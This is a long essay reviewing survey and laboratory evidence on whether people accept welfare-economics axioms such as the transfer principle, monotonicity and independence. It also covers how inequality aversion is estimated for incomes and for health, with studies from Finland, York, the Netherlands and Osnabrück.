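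This doubt predates the surveys. Schokkaert notes that Pigou, in 1912, thought the case for transfers was clear in a society of two people but found the idea of a "less unequal" distribution ambiguous in a larger one. Dalton later extended the principle to populations of any size. Amiel and Cowell (1996) argue in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle* that the early work allowed several versions of the principle, and that the version theorists have used since about 1970 may not match how people perceive inequality.

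### An axiom and its application

A formal theory has no implications for anybody's judgements until someone specifies what its terms refer to. In the Allais paradox, for example, the usual calculation treats winning nothing as the same outcome in every gamble. A defender of expected utility theory might say that winning nothing is worse after turning down a certain million, because of the regret. Suppose that 1 million has a utility of 1, 5 million has 1.2, and winning nothing has 0 without the regret and −2 with it. The certain million is then worth 1 and the alternative gamble 0.99, while in the other pair the 10% chance of 5 million is worth 0.12 and the 11% chance of 1 million is worth 0.11. Choosing the certain million in the first pair and the chance of 5 million in the second, the supposedly paradoxical combination, is now consistent with the theory.

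Researchers face a similar choice with the transfer principle, which they can apply to incomes or to well-being. But a defender who may redescribe the options after seeing the answers can rescue any axiom, so she needs a reason, independent of the answers, to think that regret or relative income belongs in the description.

Even a correct description does not settle what a rejection means for the norm. Someone who wants to revise the axiom also has to argue that the respondents' judgement is reasonable, and appealing to reflective equilibrium does not by itself provide that argument.

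The table sets out five explanations for preferring (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and a way to check each.

| Explanation | What may lie behind the answer | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The respondent did not notice the transfer | Point it out, add a question with an obvious answer, ask for reasons |
| False belief about the facts | She thinks that much of the money would go missing | Ask what she believes, or give everyone the same information |
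| Gap between income and well-being | She thinks the poorest person will feel worse off | Describe well-being as well as income |
| Misdescribed options | She objects to taking money from someone fairly poor | Keep the incomes fixed and vary how they came about |
| Disagreement with the axiom | She thinks it wrong to pass over the poorest person | See whether her answer survives the other checks and fits a pattern |

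### What respondents understood

The figure of 33 per cent is probably the least reliable of the four. In the statement, person i has x units more under programme A than under programme B, person j has x units less, and i is richer than j under both. Readers have to work out that B is more equal before they can judge the statement. Amiel and Cowell also used a questionnaire about inequality, which simply describes moving income from a richer person to a poorer one. According to Schokkaert, 59 per cent of 941 students agreed that this reduces inequality, although only 35 per cent gave the corresponding answer about the Alfaland numbers.

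To find out why such answers conflict, Jancewicz gave the inequality questionnaire to 132 students in Warsaw and interviewed ten of them (*Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*). The transfer principle was supported by 38 per cent of the students when it was put to them in numbers and 55 per cent when it was put in words, but only 23 per cent supported it both times. If the two answers had been unrelated, about 21 per cent would have done so.

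Most interviewees had not noticed that the two lists of numbers differed by a transfer. Those who rejected the transfer often pointed to the even spacing of the original incomes, which it disturbs. When they agreed with the principle in words, they had been picturing a rich person giving to a poor one, and they disliked the idea of a poor person giving to someone still poorer. Once they saw the conflict, they reluctantly gave up the principle or changed their answer about the numbers, though one kept the principle and made an exception for this case.

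How researchers count neutral answers also matters, because some of Jancewicz's interviewees had marked two distributions as equal when they did not know. In Aymeric and Magdalou's survey of 1,028 French adults, 38 per cent of answers agreed that a transfer reduced inequality, 20 per cent disagreed and 42 per cent were neutral. Adding the neutral answers to the disagreements and reporting that 62 per cent rejected the principle would be misleading, because many of the neutral answers may reflect indecision.

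Aymeric and Magdalou included test questions in which one distribution gave everybody the same income. Only 448 respondents correctly identified it as more equal all four times. In this group, agreement with the transfer principle rose to 52 per cent, so misunderstanding or inattention accounts for part of the low support, but not all of it. Even in this group, fewer than 40 per cent accepted transfers that involved neither the poorest nor the richest person. The group was also better educated than the French population, which makes its answers clearer but less representative.

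Teaching people the theory is not a good substitute for such checks. Schokkaert describes 81 students at the Hebrew University who had already learned about the Lorenz curve, a standard graph of inequality that incorporates the transfer principle. Of these students, 89 per cent supported the principle when it was presented in words, but 40 per cent did when it was presented in numbers. They had learned to endorse the verbal statement, but most either did not see what it implied or did not believe it.

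### Beliefs about existing inequality

Kuhn's eastern and western Germans, who wanted the same degree of wage inequality but held different beliefs about how much there was, are a warning about factual beliefs. Kuhn calculated the redistribution they wanted from the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1:

desired redistribution = Gini of perceived wages − Gini of justified wages

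At every age, only the first term differed between the two groups.

Correcting a belief is a more direct check than asking about it, but it can also bring self-interest into people's answers. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe an experiment in Buenos Aires in which Cruces and colleagues told some of their 1,060 respondents their actual position in the income distribution. Those who had overestimated their position then favored more redistribution. They may have done so because they now expected to gain from it, rather than because their view of fairness had changed.

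The Alfaland question is less prone to this problem because it states everybody's income, but respondents still have to fill in what it leaves out. Jancewicz's interviewees turned an income of 1 into 1, 100 or 1,000 zlotys so that they could picture it. A respondent who pictures the poorest person close to starvation may think that no programme is worth having unless it helps that person. Giving the incomes in a real currency would prevent this, but would encourage people to judge them by local ideas of a decent wage.

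### Income and well-being

Amiel and Cowell tested monotonicity with three pairs of distributions. When one person's income rose from 5 to 10 and the other three people stayed at 5, 64 per cent of respondents called it an improvement. When (4, 8, 9) became (4, 8, 20), 59 per cent said the same. The figure of 54 per cent comes from the most extreme pair, in which one person's income rose from 5 to 30 and the other three stayed at 5.

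Random mistakes are unlikely to have produced this decline. Schokkaert attributes it to respondents expecting other people to suffer when somebody pulls far ahead of them. If so, the respondents may still accept the Pareto principle.

The same idea can reconcile prioritarianism with rejecting the transfer in Alfaland. Suppose that each person's well-being is her income minus a quarter of the income gap between her and the next person up.

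| | Poorest | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being before the transfer | 0.25 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 9.25 | 13 | 32 |
| Well-being after the transfer | 0 | 4.75 | 5 | 9.25 | 13 | 32 |

Total well-being does not change, but the worst-off person loses. A prioritarian who adds the square roots of these numbers prefers the original distribution, by 11.45 to 11.06. She rejects the transfer of income but accepts the transfer principle for well-being, so her answer to Amiel and Cowell's question would look like a rejection of her own theory.

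This probably doesn't explain every rejection. McClelland and Rohrbaugh found in 1978 that support for the Pareto principle was limited even when the question was about utility. In a more recent study of Americans, Weinzierl told respondents both the incomes and the well-being of the people in the example. One person lost well-being as inequality grew, apparently through envy, and about half the respondents did not accept this as a reason to compensate that person. If many people refuse to count such losses, a defender cannot assume that concern about them explains the answers in Alfaland. She would have to ask the same respondents both questions.

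### What a list of incomes leaves out

Respondents may also care about something other than income or well-being. A sentence about a transfer describes an event in which somebody loses, whereas two lists of numbers describe only two states. Answers from Jancewicz's students suggest that this matters. When asked about adding the same sum to every income, 60 per cent thought inequality would stay the same, but only 50 per cent thought so when asked about taking the same sum away. One interviewee said that logically the answer should be the same, but that people who now had to count every penny would live in a worse atmosphere.

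Under a social welfare function, if (5, 8, 10) and (10, 13, 15) are equally unequal, it makes no difference which came first. People whose answers depend on the order may be judging the change itself, in which case the model has left out part of what they were asked to evaluate. A researcher could present the two Alfaland lists to one group as alternative programmes, and to another as a payment that the person with 7 must make to the person with 4. If only the second group rejected the transfer, they would be objecting to the forced payment rather than the resulting distribution.

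### Disagreement with the axiom itself

The best evidence of real disagreement comes from people's support for narrower principles. Aymeric and Magdalou tested two conditions that Chateauneuf and Moyes proposed in 2006, both of which the Alfaland transfer violates. One is solidarity among the poor, which requires that if a person receives money, everyone poorer receives at least as much. The other is solidarity among the rich, which requires that if a person pays, everyone richer pays at least as much.

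| Transfer satisfies | Share of all answers that saw less inequality |
|---|---|
| Both conditions | 45% |
| Solidarity among the poor only | 42% |
| Solidarity among the rich only | 38% |
| Neither condition | 32% |

Among the 448 people who passed every test question, support was 67 per cent for transfers that met both conditions and less than 40 per cent for those that met neither. The broad pattern held for all the starting distributions, including uneven ones, so a preference for even spacing cannot fully explain it. It also held, with smaller differences, when respondents read the principles in words. Confusion might lead people to reject transfers in general, but it is hard to see why it would lead them to prefer exactly those that leave nobody behind.

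However, these answers concern inequality, and a person could think that a transfer increases inequality but is still worth making. The answers therefore do not directly show what people want a social welfare function to recommend.

A theorist who accepts the disagreement as genuine has to give up more than one detail of the theory. Chateauneuf and Moyes proved that if a function that adds up a value for each income ranks every transfer meeting both conditions as an improvement, it must rank the Alfaland transfer as an improvement too. A function that weights incomes by their rank can separate these kinds of transfer, but it ranks the Alfaland transfer as a worsening only if the third-poorest person's income has more weight than the second-poorest person's, which is a strange way to give priority to the worse off. Saying that the respondents care about the gaps between people seems more faithful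 to their apparent reason, but it would take the theorist away from prioritarianism.

### The laboratory results on monotonicity

People satisfy monotonicity much more often in laboratory experiments than in questionnaires. Traub and colleagues had students in Hannover rank 12 distributions among five people. The students' rankings satisfied it in 91.8 per cent of the relevant comparisons behind a veil of ignorance and in 82.5 per cent when the students ranked as spectators. For the transfer principle, the figures were 57.8 and 61.6 per cent. (Studies of this kind usually call monotonicity "Pareto", although they apply it to money.)

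The choice of distributions explains much of the contrast. In 15 pairs on Traub's list, one distribution gives each rank at least as much as the other and some ranks more. The better distribution is always (35, 35, 50, 55, 60) or (35, 35, 35, 45, 90), in thousands, and in all 15 pairs the poorest person gains. No pair resembles the move from (5, 5, 5, 5) to (5, 5, 5, 30), in which only the richest person gains. Someone who cared only about the lowest income would have agreed with monotonicity every time. The result does not contradict Amiel and Cowell's, because Traub's list leaves out the kind of case on which people disagree.

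Self-interest probably adds to the difference. Beckman and colleagues had groups of five vote between two sets of payoffs, one of which paid at least one member more than the other did and paid nobody less. Voters behind a veil of ignorance, any of whom might be the one to gain, rejected the higher payoffs in only about 10 per cent of comparisons. Rejections were more common when voters knew their positions, reaching 28 per cent in China. Amiel and Cowell's respondents had no money at stake, so they had no personal gain to weigh against a dislike of the wider gap.

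The laboratory and questionnaire results on transfers agree more closely than the percentages suggest. Traub's students had to rank the distributions without ties, so a student who ranked them at random would have satisfied the transfer principle half the time. Traub and colleagues attributed the failures of monotonicity to error because they were about as frequent whether or not the larger total came with more inequality. Error may also explain some of the rejected transfers, but students violated the transfer principle more than twice as often as monotonicity.

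On average, the spectators in Hannover also ranked (20, 25, 30, 35, 40) slightly above an income of 30 for everyone, which an objection to isolating the poorest doesn't explain. They apparently thought some inequality was better than none, even though it left the poorest person with a third less and didn't raise the total. Prioritarianism rules out that preference if the incomes represent well-being.

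### Luck, effort and choice

The people of Alfaland differ only in income, so none of them can deserve more than another. When people also differ in what they have done, the evidence counts against welfarism itself, as did the contrast between needs and tastes in the fruit problem. In Almås and colleagues' study, about 80 per cent of Norwegian spectators divided the workers' pay equally when chance had decided who was paid, compared with 35 per cent when the money had gone to the more productive worker.

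A welfarist can reply that the more productive worker may have worked harder, and so may need more money to be as well off as the other. That reply works less well for a 2013 experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, in which participants chose between a safe option and a risky one, and spectators then divided each pair's total earnings. Spectators evened out the earnings of a lucky and an unlucky risk-taker, but did not take from a person who had played safe to help one who had gambled and lost. The unlucky gambler has less than the cautious person, so a prioritarian who treats these earnings as a measure of well-being would transfer something to him. Spectators evidently thought he had no claim on someone who had declined the gamble.

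Incentives cannot fully justify the spectators' decision, because the gambles were already over. They may have applied a rule that makes sense in ordinary life, where compensating losers encourages recklessness. An experimenter could ask them for their reasons to find out. Mollerstrom and colleagues similarly found that when people could insure against a risk, spectators were less willing to compensate bad luck if the victims had not tried to control it.

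People might reward effort only in artificial games, or only when their answers have no real consequences. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, tested the second possibility with 1,602 American adults. Respondents saw pairs of people described by gender, age, education, parents' education, working hours and earnings, and could redistribute the earnings between them. Half the design was hypothetical. In the other half, respondents knew that one of the people was real and that one respondent's choice would set this person's pay for a month, at between $500 and $5,700.

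The two groups made almost identical choices. Most respondents took a position between complete equality and leaving earnings alone, and both education and working hours influenced what they thought fair. The similarity between the groups is good evidence that respondents' concern with effort does not arise because the questions are hypothetical, although any one respondent had only a small chance of deciding the real person's pay. Individual answers were less steady, with a correlation of 0.56 between choices on some of the same pairs made a week apart. A single answer is therefore a rough guide to what one person thinks, even if the average over many people is informative.

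Some theorists respond by changing the account of well-being. Schokkaert and Tarroux mention theories of fair allocation, which build responsibility into the measure so that the unlucky gambler does not count as worse off. The social welfare function can then stay as it is. But "well-being" may no longer correspond to anything the gambler feels, and a respondent can accept the resulting ranking without accepting that measure.

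### Taxes and the incomes before them

A welfarist judges a tax by the well-being it leaves people with. On a rival view, equal sacrifice, everyone should give up the same amount of well-being, so their incomes before tax also matter. Suppose two people earn 80 and 20, the government needs 20, and well-being is the logarithm of income. Equal sacrifice then requires a 20 per cent tax on both, which leaves them with 64 and 16 and lowers each person's well-being by about 0.22. If taxes do not affect how much people work, a prioritarian would leave each with 40. She would do the same if they had earned 50 each, since she has 80 to distribute either way.

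Weinzierl had Americans rank tax policies based on different theories. Equal sacrifice, which in his case also meant a proportional tax, was more popular than either the utilitarian policy or the maximin policy. A mixture that gave equal sacrifice a weight of only 0.2 was more popular still. Respondents seem to have wanted to moderate the usual objective rather than abandon it.

In another study, Weinzierl found that people resisted complete equality even when the original difference was due entirely to luck and redistribution would not discourage work. Many preferred to tax people according to the benefit they receive from the state, and those who resisted equality more strongly were more likely to prefer this. This correlation is some evidence that the answers reflect a view about taxation rather than a misunderstanding.

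Tarroux found in France that people's rankings can depend on how the options are described. His respondents first ranked final distributions of income. They then learned the average tax rates that produced them, and a majority changed their minds in favour of a progressive tax. A welfarist would regard the tax rates as irrelevant because the final incomes had not changed. She could reply that people use progressive rates as a sign of a fair result, but these respondents had already seen the result. If they still preferred the progressive tax after an interviewer pointed this out, it would be hard to deny that they cared about how the tax burden was shared.

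## Estimating how much weight people give to equality

Some economists leave these objections aside, take the Atkinson function as given and use people's answers only to estimate e. They need a value for e because policy advice can depend heavily on it. In *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007) mention the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which in effect set e at 1. The economist Partha Dasgupta objected that this was too low. A higher value would justify much slower cuts in emissions, to spare today's poor.

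Pirttilä and Uusitalo used a survey of Finnish adults to compare the two main ways of estimating e (the final version of the study is *A 'Leaky Bucket' in the Real World*, 2010). In 2006 they posted a questionnaire to a random sample of 3,000 people aged 18 to 75. Only 45 per cent replied, so they weighted the answers to match the population by sex, age, education and employment. Each respondent answered one question of each kind, both designed around the same value of e, which was 0.5, 1, 2 or 3.

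### The leaky bucket

In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. The more leakage a person will tolerate, the higher her e, the weight she gives to equality. In the version of the question for e = 1, respondents considered a tax increase on people with a disposable income above 3,300 euros a month to benefit people with less than 800. Only 25 of every 100 euros would reach the poor, because high earners might work less and administration costs money.

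Under the Atkinson function, a euro counts (3300/800)^e times as much for someone with 800 as for someone with 3,300. If a quarter of the money arrives, the transfer breaks even when

0.25 × (3300/800)^e = 1

This gives e = ln 4 / ln 4.125, or about 0.98. Anyone with a higher e should support the proposal, and anyone with a lower e should oppose it.

| e in the design | Reaches the poor, per 100 euros | In favour | Against | Cannot say |
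|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 29.6% | 36.3% | 34.1% |
| 1 | 25 | 28.6% | 36.5% | 34.9% |
| 2 | 6 | 23.1% | 45.5% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 23.5% | 44.1% | 32.4% |

Opponents outnumbered supporters even when half the money reached the poor, so Pirttilä and Uusitalo put the median e below 0.5. But when the amount reaching the poor fell from 50 euros to 1.50, support fell by only six percentage points. Taken literally, this means that nearly a quarter of Finns have an e above 3 and hardly anyone has an e between 0.5 and 3. It seems more likely that many respondents were simply for or against taxing the rich to help the poor, and paid little attention to how much money was lost. If so, their answers are little help in estimating e.

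### Choosing between whole distributions

The other method is to ask people to choose between two complete distributions, one more equal and one with a higher average income. Pirttilä and Uusitalo presented the distributions as possible outcomes of wage negotiations. In the more equal one, a low earner gets 1,570 euros a month, a middle earner 2,340 and a high earner 3,480. These figures were close to actual Finnish wages, though the question did not mention this. The less equal distribution differed between versions of the question.

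| e in the design | Alternative wages (low, middle, high) | Prefer the more equal wages | Prefer the alternative | Break-even e for the three wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,045, 2,580, 6,371 | 71.7% | 8.2% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1,280, 2,580, 5,190 | 66.0% | 8.9% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1,460, 2,580, 4,560 | 60.7% | 12.5% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,540, 2,580, 4,340 | 58.2% | 18.7% | 5.2 |

A majority preferred the more equal wages in every version, so Pirttilä and Uusitalo concluded that the median e was above 3. The other method gave an estimated median below 0.5 for the same people.

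The last column shows that the conflict is even larger. If the three wages have equal weight, the sum of their logarithms is 23.56 for the alternative and 23.27 for the more equal wages, so someone with e = 1 should clearly prefer the alternative. Schokkaert and Tarroux, who reprint the version for e = 1, say that this person should be indifferent, but indifference comes just below e = 2.

The wages are the same in the 2007 paper, so this is not a copying error. The paper's formula calculates how much extra inequality would cancel out a 10 per cent rise in the mean wage, but the wages in the question raise the median by 10 per cent. In the log-normal distribution that Pirttilä and Uusitalo assumed, greater inequality pushes the mean further above the median, so the mean rose by more than 10 per cent and the alternative was more attractive than they intended. For the complete distributions,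 the break-even value is one higher than in the design. The majority for equality in the last version therefore implies a median e above 4, or above 5 if only the three wages count. The leaky-bucket values do not need this correction.

### Explaining the conflict

Earlier studies of students found a similar gap. Pirttilä and Uusitalo report that Amiel, Creedy and Hurn obtained a median e between 0.1 and 0.2 with a leaky-bucket experiment, while Carlsson and colleagues obtained a median between 1 and 2 by asking students to choose between distributions. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a laboratory experiment by Hong and colleagues that gave a result in between. Spectators divided money between two other people, and giving more to one took a varying amount from the other. The median answer corresponds to an e of about 0.8.

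In Finland, individuals also gave pairs of answers that no single value of e can fit. Of the 505 respondents who opposed the leaky transfer, 320 preferred the more equal wages.

One explanation is a preference for the status quo. Schokkaert and Tarroux note that the tax would change an existing situation, while the wage question makes the more equal distribution sound like the starting point. A person who dislikes change would reject both the tax and the wider wage gap. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because studies with other wording found a similar discrepancy.

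The two questions also differ in what happens to the poor. Rejecting the tax leaves them where they are, but choosing the alternative wages makes low earners worse off. In the last version, the low earner would lose only 30 euros, while the middle earner would gain 240 and the high earner 860, yet 58 per cent still preferred the more equal wages. A researcher could add a version in which the low earner also gains 30 euros. Support for the more equal wages should then fall sharply if respondents had been protecting the low earner from a loss, but remain high if they objected to the wider gap.

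Schokkaert and Tarroux also suggest distrust of government as an explanation, since it seemed to reduce support for redistribution in Kuziemko and colleagues' American study. The tax question may have encouraged distrust by mentioning administrative costs. But Schokkaert and Tarroux consider distrust less of a problem in Europe than in the United States, so it is unlikely to be the main reason in Finland.

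Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that people may want fair wages but oppose unconditional transfers to those who do not work. Everyone in the wage question has a job, and Finns were used to central negotiations over pay. This seems the most plausible explanation, since it accounts for the 320 people who gave both answers and fits the evidence that people care how income differences arise. It is untested because the survey did not vary the reason for the leak or specify whether the recipients worked. If it is right, averaging the two estimates would be a mistake, because people's concern for equality depends on where the money comes from.

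Both measures predicted opinions about the level of taxation, progressive taxes and unemployment benefits. The answers therefore reflect real attitudes, but this does not show which estimate of e is right, because a measure can rise with people's concern for equality even if its values are consistently too high or too low.

Researchers can infer e from tax schedules instead of survey answers, and *The atlas of inequality aversion* mentions these schedules as one source of data. But a tax schedule also reflects lobbying and compromise between parties, so it is poor evidence of anyone's impartial judgement.

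### Why e does not reveal prioritarianism

Even a reliable estimate of e would not show whether people are prioritarians. Suppose that a person with income y has well-being

w = y^(1−r) / (1−r), with r between 0 and 1

The higher r is, the faster extra income loses its value to the person who receives it. A utilitarian adds up these levels of well-being, while a prioritarian adds up

w^(1−g) / (1−g)

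where g is the strength of her priority to the worse off. In her sum, each income has the exponent (1−r)(1−g). In the Atkinson function it has the exponent 1−e. The two therefore rank all distributions of income in the same way when

1 − e = (1 − r)(1 − g), or e = r + g(1 − r)

With r = 0.5, a utilitarian (g = 0) has an e of 0.5, and a prioritarian with g = 0.5 has an e of 0.75. But a utilitarian who thinks r is 0.75 also has an e of 0.75, so she and the prioritarian would give the same answer to every question about income.

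The formula also shows that, in Finland, the same population could appear to give the worse off either more or less weight than a utilitarian would, depending on the method. If r is 0.5, a median e below 0.5 implies a negative g, which means giving them less weight. A median above 4 implies a g above 7, which means giving them very strong priority.

To separate g from r, researchers need data on how income affects well-being. Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest using studies of risk. Suppose someone is indifferent between 2,250 euros for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 4,000. If she maximises expected well-being, her r is 0.5, because the square root of 2,250 is the average of the square roots of 1,000 and 4,000. If her answers as a spectator imply an e of 0.75, her g is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.5.

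This works only if her caution reflects the diminishing value of money. If she also dislikes risk for its own sake, the researcher will overestimate r from the gamble and so underestimate g. A spectator's judgement also depends on what she thinks money does for other people, which may differ from what it does for her. Cettolin and Riedl's experiment in Maastricht, which Schokkaert and Tarroux review, included a suitable measure. Before the main task, the spectators reported their beliefs about other people's attitudes to risk, and the average belief corresponds to an r of 0.28.

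A further complication is that r may be 1 or more. Among Heufer and colleagues' students in Xiamen, the median estimate of risk aversion was 1.04. For an r above 1, the formula makes every level of well-being negative, so g no longer has its usual meaning. The researcher then has to choose which level of well-being counts as zero, and this choice can affect a prioritarian ranking.

Researchers can avoid inferring r by stating people's well-being in the question, as Weinzierl did, though respondents may find units of well-being hard to imagine. Either way, researchers have to choose a measure of well-being. *What is the general Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) quotes the economists Fleurbaey and Maniquet, who call the choice of a utility measure "always strongly value laden". If they are right, researchers cannot tell from data alone how much of e is due to r and how much to g.

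### Much larger numbers for health

Estimates for health are often much higher than those for income. Schokkaert and Tarroux report values between 1 and 10 for inequality in health alone. They report much larger values for differences in health between richer and poorer groups, including 29 from a study by Dolan and Tsuchiya. They suggest that respondents favour the less healthy group more strongly when it is also poor.

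The figure of 29 comes from interviews with York residents, described in *Determining the parameters in a social welfare function using stated preference data* (Dolan and Tsuchiya, 2010). The 66 people who answered the question about social class learned that people in the highest class lived to 78 on average and those in the lowest to 73. One programme would add two years to both. The other would add four years to the lowest class and nothing to the highest. If respondents chose the second programme, the interviewer gradually reduced its benefit until they switched.

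The median respondent was indifferent between life expectancies of 80 and 75 under the first programme and 78 and 75.5 under the second, so she would give up two years for the highest class to gain half a year for the lowest. This rate of four to one is the same as in the leaky-bucket question for e = 1. The parameter is much higher here because the function depends on ratios, and the life expectancies differ by only about 7 per cent, while an income of 3,300 is more than four times an income of 800. It takes a very large exponent to turn such a small difference into a weight of four.

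It is therefore more informative to compare the weight on a small gain to the worse-off group, relative to the same gain to the better-off group. With h for the health of each group, this is

weight = (h of the better off / h of the worse off)^e

In York, (78/73)^28.9 gives a weight of 6.8. An e of 1.35 would give the same weight for incomes of 3,300 and 800.

Later studies in other countries used quality-adjusted life expectancy, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* reports a 2023 survey that compared fifths of the population by social vulnerability. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, asked each respondent first about two unlabelled groups with quality-adjusted life expectancies of 74 and 62 years, then about the richest and poorest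 fifths with the same figures.

| Study | Groups | Median e | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolan and Tsuchiya | Highest and lowest social class | 28.9 | 6.8 |
| Dolan and Tsuchiya | Healthiest and unhealthiest fifth | 28.9 | 6.8 |
| Dolan and Tsuchiya | Women and men | 0 | 1 |
| *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* | Least and most socially vulnerable fifth | 12.12 | 6.7 |
| Robson and colleagues | Unlabelled groups | 5.36 | 2.6 |
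| Robson and colleagues | Richest and poorest fifth | 5.36 | 2.6 |

The York and American weights are almost equal, although one parameter is more than twice the other. The Dutch weight is lower, but by much less than comparing 5.36 with 28.9 suggests.

The table also gives reason to doubt that poverty explains the figure of 29. In York the median was the same when the groups differed only in health, although only 33 people answered that version. In the Netherlands the labels "richest" and "poorest" did not change the median either. Among Dutch respondents whose answers allowed a comparison, about half gave the worse-off group the same priority with and without the labels, 31 per cent gave it more priority once they saw the labels, and 18 per cent gave it less. Some people seem to care about the combination of poverty and ill health, but differences in study design probably explain much of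 the contrast that Schokkaert and Tarroux draw.

Other labels mattered much more. When Dolan and Tsuchiya described the same five-year gap as a difference between women and men, the median respondent would not give up any life expectancy to help men catch up. Only 31 people answered this version, but 20 of them would not favour men even when the total benefit was the same. They may have thought that men were responsible for their shorter lives, or that women were worse off in other ways. An Atkinson function of life expectancy cannot represent either reason.

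### How far an estimate can travel

If e were a fixed feature of people's ethical views, an estimate based on one gap in health would predict their answers about another. With e = 28.9, the York respondents would give the worse-off group in the Dutch question about 166 times as much weight as the better-off group. The median ratio among the Dutch respondents was 2.6. The two populations may differ, but hardly by that much. A researcher could test whether e is fixed by asking the same people about several gaps. Until someone does, applying an estimate to a gap very different from the original one would be rash.

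Small changes in an answer can also produce large changes in the estimate. The median Dutch respondent would sacrifice 2.5 years of total health gain for a more equal distribution. Someone who would sacrifice 3 years has an e of 7.4, and someone who would sacrifice 3.5 years has an e of 10.9. At 4 years, e is infinite because only the worse-off group counts. These studies report medians because a few extreme answers would dominate a mean.

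Some answers do not fit the function at all. In York, 13 of the 66 respondents asked about social class chose the second programme even when it gave the lowest class no more than the first did and gave the highest class two years less. They may have cared about the gap itself, or grown used to choosing the same programme as its benefit shrank. The bars in the printed charts did not start at zero, which exaggerated the inequality.

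Robson and colleagues checked whether their respondents could read a graph, understood the task, took enough time and answered consistently. Of the 1,101 respondents, 472 passed all the checks and gave answers that fitted one of the researchers' categories. Better-quality answers were less often extreme, and the same is true of answers from people who have received feedback on their choices. Excluding more than half the sample probably makes the estimate a better measure of considered views, but weighting the respondents who remained by age, sex and education cannot make them typical in how carefully they think about such questions.

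Researchers from 12 countries discussed these difficulties at a workshop in November 2024. According to *Strengthening Methods and International Evidence on Health Inequality Aversion*, they agreed that people's existing preferences are often incomplete or inconsistent, and that comparisons between broad categories of aversion are more robust than comparisons between exact values. Judged by broad category, the York, American and Dutch results for richer and poorer groups largely agree, since each median lies between maximising total health and maximin. But that category is too broad to settle many real choices. Under the York estimate, it is just acceptable for the highest class to lose two years so that the lowest gains half a year, but under the Dutch estimate that loss is far too large.

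## Giving respondents the chance to reconsider

Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents had five minutes to divide the fruit, and most of Jancewicz's interviewees did not notice that the two lists of incomes differed by a transfer. First answers like these may not be people's considered judgements. To check whether people stand by their answers, a researcher can show each person where her answer conflicts with an axiom and let her decide which to give up. If she changes her answer, she apparently regards the first one as a mistake. If she understands the conflict and rejects the axiom, her answer is better evidence against it than a hasty one.

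The best-developed experiments of this kind concern choices under risk, and much of the dispute is about the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

### The Allais choices

Allais's two choices are easier to follow as a draw of one ticket from a hundred, with prizes in millions of French francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
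| Gamble on 500 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| 11% chance of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% chance of 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The first choice is between the top two options and the second is between the bottom two. People commonly choose the certain 100 in the first and the 10 per cent chance of 500 in the second. The objection is that, within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so they give her no reason to prefer either. The two choices are identical on the other 11 tickets, so someone who takes the safer option in one should also take it in the other.

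The independence axiom makes this argument general. In symbols, for any probability α between 0 and 1,

X is better than Y exactly when α·X + (1 − α)·Z is better than α·Y + (1 − α)·Z

To apply the axiom, Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, introduces a gamble L that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. An 11 per cent chance of playing L is a 10 per cent chance of winning 500, because 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10. The four options are then:

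Certain 100 = 0.11 · (100) + 0.89 · (100)

Gamble on 500 = 0.11 · L + 0.89 · (100)

11% chance of 100 = 0.11 · (100) + 0.89 · (0)

10% chance of 500 = 0.11 · L + 0.89 · (0)

Independence implies that a person who prefers the certain 100 to the gamble on 500 must also prefer 100 to L, and that a person who prefers the 10 per cent chance of 500 to the 11 per cent chance of 100 must also prefer L to 100. Nobody can prefer 100 to L and also L to 100, so the common answers violate the axiom.

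The derivation also needs the assumption that a gamble whose prize is another gamble is equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. Mongin notes that people may be unable or unwilling to treat the two alike. Someone who treats them differently could give the common answers without rejecting independence.

Allais defended these answers with a very prudent person in mind. If she gambles instead of taking the certain 500, and ticket 1 is drawn, she loses a fortune she could have had for sure. In the other choice, she will probably win nothing whichever option she picks. Savage, who changed his mind, wrote that he had "corrected an error".

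According to Mongin, Allais meant the case as an argument about what a rational person would choose, not as a prediction of what people do choose. Mongin suggests that experiments can contribute to such an argument if researchers record participants' reflective judgements as well as their choices, and give special attention to those whose judgements show them to be rational. Researchers would have to identify these participants without relying on expected utility theory, or the test would be circular.

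### Arguments for and against the axiom

In 1968, MacCrimmon gave people decisions designed to make them violate such axioms, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that this early work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. It also criticises the early studies for small samples, weak or absent payments and procedures that let the experimenter guide the participant. When an expert explains what is wrong with a participant's answer, she may change it only to be polite.

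Slovic and Tversky (1974) used written arguments instead of conversation. Participants who had violated the independence axiom in the Allais choices read an argument for it, and those who had followed it read an argument for Allais's position. All then chose again. Few changed their answers, and violating the axiom remained the most common response. However, the study had only 29 participants, and their choices were hypothetical.

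*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes newer experiments that repeated this test to modern standards. Again, participants often kept answers that broke the axiom. In one experiment, at the University of Osnabrück, 147 people faced a version of the Allais choices with real prizes. At first, 60 of them broke the axiom. After reading the argument for it, 32 of the 60 switched to answers that satisfied it. But of the 87 who had respected the axiom, 33 broke it after reading Allais's argument, so the number of violations hardly changed, from 60 to 61.

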